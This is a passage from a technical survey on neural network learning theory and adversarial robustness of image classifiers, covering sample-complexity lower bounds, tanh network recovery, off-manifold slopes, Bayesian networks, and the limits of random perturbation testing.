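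Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened the limits on convergence rates for average errors. In the sup norm, the upper limit on the rate is still $1/d$. They also found that for neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the starting state of a physical system, the largest error over a compact set of input functions may fall more slowly than any inverse power of the number of samples.

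### Easier targets and harmless bumps

These lower bounds concern the worst target in a class. A learner that knows more about the target may need far fewer samples. For example, $m$ samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree less than $m$. Berner and colleagues note that a learner that knew the target was close to a polynomial could fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network, though this would be very different from ordinary deep learning. They leave open whether typical network targets are hard to learn or only exceptional ones. The target for natural images may well be easier to learn than the worst network, but nobody can describe it precisely enough to prove this.

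The hard targets in the proof also differ from ordinary adversarial examples. Each target has a bump that the learner misses, whereas in an ordinary adversarial example the network's score has the bump and the correct label stays the same. A learner could therefore use the fact that correct labels don't change over small distances. This rules out very narrow bumps in the target, but not the bumps 0.2 wide that a million samples can miss in ten dimensions.

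Missing one such bump makes the sup-norm error large but hardly affects the robust risk. Suppose the inputs are evenly spread over the ten-dimensional cube and an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.1. The attacker can move an input to an error inside the bump only if the input lies in a cube of side 0.4 around the bump, and that cube contains about 0.01% of all inputs. So the lower bounds rule out a general guarantee of sup-norm accuracy for these classes, but they don't imply that a learner must have adversarial examples near most inputs.

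### Exact recovery of smooth networks

The proof relies on a bump that is exactly zero at every sample, and ReLU networks can produce one because they are piecewise linear. Networks that use $\tanh$ cannot, because their scores are analytic, and a nonzero analytic function can't vanish throughout an open region. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) uses this property to get around the lower bounds, at least in principle.

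They consider networks with a fixed layout and $P$ parameters. A setting of the parameters is regular if every hidden unit has some nonzero incoming weight and some nonzero outgoing weight, and no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. Almost every setting is regular. For any closed and bounded set of regular settings, almost every choice of $2P+1$ sample points $x_i$ has a constant $\delta > 0$ such that, for any two networks $u$ and $v$ in the set,

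$$\sup_x |u(x) - v(x)| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\delta}\,\max_i |u(x_i) - v(x_i)|,$$

where the supremum is over a bounded region of inputs. A network with 10 million parameters would therefore need only about 20 million samples, whatever the input dimension.

The drawback is that $\delta$ may be tiny, and the theorem gives no lower limit for it. For example, half the difference between two $\tanh$ units,

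$$\tfrac12\tanh\big(200(x - 0.49)\big) - \tfrac12\tanh\big(200(x - 0.51)\big),$$

has a peak of 0.96 at $x = 0.5$ but is only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ at $x = 0.6$. Exact samples at 0.6 and beyond would reveal it, but ordinary computer arithmetic would usually round it away. If $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$ and the sample values are off by $10^{-7}$, the guaranteed sup-norm error is 1,000, which is useless.

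Grohs and Trödler had previously shown that rounding the samples can restore some of the difficulty. With $m$ rounded samples, and under certain conditions on the network, no learner can guarantee a root-mean-square error that falls faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$ until $m$ reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth. The limit is stricter for measures that give more weight to large errors. For example, when the measure is the tenth root of the average tenth power of the error, the guaranteed error can fall no faster than $m^{-1/10}$. Their new guarantee for training is also local, since it says that versions of two standard methods, gradient descent and Gauss–Newton, converge to the correct network if they start close enough to it. An image classifier has no such starting point, it learns from category labels rather than exact scores, and nobody knows whether any network of its size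 matches the correct function.

### From average error to largest error

Average accuracy is much easier to learn and to measure, and, as in regression, a limit on the slope converts it into uniform accuracy. If the absolute difference between the learned and target scores changes by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance and reaches $M$ at some input, it is at least $M/2$ throughout the ball of radius $M/2$ around that input. For inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, and a ball that fits inside it, this gives

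$$\text{mean error} \;\geq\; \frac{M}{2}\,V_d\left(\frac{M}{2}\right)^{d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The value of $V_d$ is 2 in one dimension and about 2.55 in ten.

A mean error of 0.0001 therefore limits $M$ to at most about 0.014 in one dimension, but only to about 0.8 in ten. These limits can be tightened because the error is at least $M - r$ at distance $r$ from the peak. If the whole ball of radius $M$ fits inside the cube, they fall to 0.010 and 0.49. In a hundred dimensions, an error with a peak of 0.5 at the centre of the cube can add as little as about $10^{-72}$ to the mean, so a measured average barely constrains the peak.

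These figures also assume a slope of at most 1. If the slope can be as large as 10, the limit in ten dimensions rises from 0.49 to about 4, which is too large to be useful for a score whose target is $-1$ or $+1$.

Ordinary training doesn't usefully limit the slope, because a steep spike between the training inputs doesn't raise the loss. We can calculate an upper limit from the weights, but the limits for the layers multiply, as they did for AlexNet. If the squared weights in each of seven layers add up to at most 4, each layer's limit is 2 and the product is $2^7 = 128$. A network with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 2 attains this slope, so no smaller limit holds for all such networks. If we know only that each weight is at most 2, and the network has 15 inputs and 45 units per hidden layer, the product is about $4 \times 10^{12}$.

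A trained network's steepest slope may be much smaller than its layer-by-layer limit, since the layers need not all stretch the same direction. But measuring the slope at sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on the steepest slope, because the network may be steeper between those inputs. Training methods that limit the slope, like the penalised estimator of Shi and colleagues, avoid this problem, but in high dimension a moderate limit is still too weak for average accuracy to imply uniform accuracy.

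### Directions that lead off the data

The conversion also assumes that the data fill the cube. If they lie on a thin surface inside it, even perfect accuracy on all possible data doesn't limit the errors off the surface. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane and the target score there is $x_1$. The function $x_1 + a\,x_2$ fits the data perfectly for every $a$. With $a = 100$, an attacker who changes $x_2$ by 0.01 changes the score by 1.

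Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that very wide networks have the same freedom. Take any smooth target on a smooth closed surface, any point on the surface, and any desired slope in the directions perpendicular to it. Some infinitely wide network then fits the target on the whole surface and has that slope at that point, and another fits equally well but has the opposite slope. (Strictly, the approximation theorem that they use gives a fit to within any chosen error, not an exact one.)

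They also argue that if a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, the gradient of the loss can't point along the surface, so a gradient-based attack must lead off it. This argument works better for the score than for the loss. With squared error, the loss is at its minimum on a perfectly fitted input, so its gradient is zero in every direction, however steep the score is. The free slope $a$ in the example still makes the classifier vulnerable, but the result doesn't imply that every network whose data lie on a thin surface has adversarial examples.

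Bayesian neural networks are a possible remedy. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, and the prediction is the average output of networks drawn from that distribution. If networks with opposite off-surface slopes are equally likely, these slopes cancel in the average.

Bortolussi and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors on the weights, the slopes of the networks' scores perpendicular to the data cancel exactly on average if the data lie in a linear subspace. For regression, the average score is a weighted sum of terms $K(x, x_i)$, one for each training input $x_i$, where $K$ depends only on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$ and their inner product. A tiny step from $x$ perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change the inner products and changes the length of $x$ only to second order, so the average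 score has zero slope in that direction. Bortolussi and colleagues also extended the result to classification.

This explanation depends less on Bayesian averaging than it may seem. The average score has the same form as the kernel regression that Bachmann and colleagues used for infinitely wide networks, so a single function fitted by that regression would also have no off-surface slope. But a network trained by gradient descent starts from random weights, which give it some off-surface slope, and training on the surface may leave some of that slope in place.

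In a test with data on a line in the plane, Bortolussi and colleagues found that the average slope of Bayesian networks in the direction off the line was close to zero and shrank as the networks got wider. Ordinary networks had much larger slopes, although these also shrank with width. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian networks were generally more robust than ordinary ones against three gradient-based attacks. They were also more robust against an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of using its gradients.

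The experiments also included more than a thousand networks trained on these two datasets. Among the ordinary networks with high accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Among Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but relatively accurate way to sample the weights, the more accurate ones were also more robust. A faster approximation gave less consistent results.

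The Bayesian networks may be less robust than the attacks suggested. Gradient-based attacks have little to follow when the average has almost no slope, whether or not there is an error nearby. A 15-step attack did about as well as a single-step one on these networks, which could mean that there were few errors to find or that the gradients were uninformative. The theorem covers only the slope at points on the surface, so it doesn't rule out errors a short distance away. Natural images also don't form a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation if the surface is nearly flat around each image, but they haven't proved it.

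### Why random tests miss these errors

Testing estimates how common errors are, but it doesn't show how large they can be or how close they lie to other inputs, so it can't replace a proof of uniform accuracy. If a classifier makes no errors on a million random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error probability is below about 0.000003. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, errors with that probability could still fill a smaller cube of side 0.28.

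The errors could also be spread out, like those of the 100-interval classifier. If its intervals were narrowed until the error rate was one in ten million, that classifier would pass a test of a million random inputs about 90% of the time, even though every input would still be within about 0.005 of an error.

Testing random perturbations around a particular image seems more promising, but in high dimension it is very inefficient. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered an input at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat decision boundary in $n$ dimensions. If we perturb the input to a random point within distance $\delta \geq \varepsilon$ of it, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

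$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, this is about $10^{-192}$ for $\delta = 2\varepsilon$ and $10^{-7}$ for $\delta = 10\varepsilon$. A random perturbation is spread over all dimensions, so it typically moves the input towards the boundary by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the perturbation's length, which is about 1/55 here.

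To compare this with real networks, Sutton and colleagues attacked test images and then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image they had attacked successfully. These perturbations were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack they had found. For the first three datasets, they trained networks on pairs of classes, and the figures are medians over these pairs. The ImageNet network, the standard ResNet50, distinguishes 1,000 classes.

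| Share of test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, some random perturbation succeeds, up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not reported |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not reported |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

Random testing with perturbations twice as long as a successful attack would therefore have missed almost all of the vulnerable images.

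But random perturbations succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times the attack length, 2,000 perturbations should succeed on at most about 0.02% of the images, but they succeeded on 40.6%. Curved boundaries could explain part of the difference. The attacks may also have missed closer errors. If the nearest error were half as far away as the attack found, the bound on a single perturbation's chance of success would rise from $10^{-7}$ to about 1%.

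Sutton and colleagues also showed that a classifier can be vulnerable in this way without any failure of learning. In one of their models, the inputs of each class are spread over a ball of radius 1, and the classifier separates the classes with a flat cut halfway between the two centres. With 10,000 dimensions and centres 0.1 apart, their bounds imply that it misclassifies fewer than two inputs in a million, but that a perturbation of length 0.1 can make it misclassify nearly every input. Random perturbations of length up to 0.5 cause an error at most about 0.4% of the time. The cut is the best classifier for evenly filled balls, so a better learner wouldn't remove these adversarial examples. But the classes in this model are very close together, unlike the well-separated images Yang and colleagues measured.

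In experiments on CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability to attack, even when the noise was large enough to greatly lower their accuracy.
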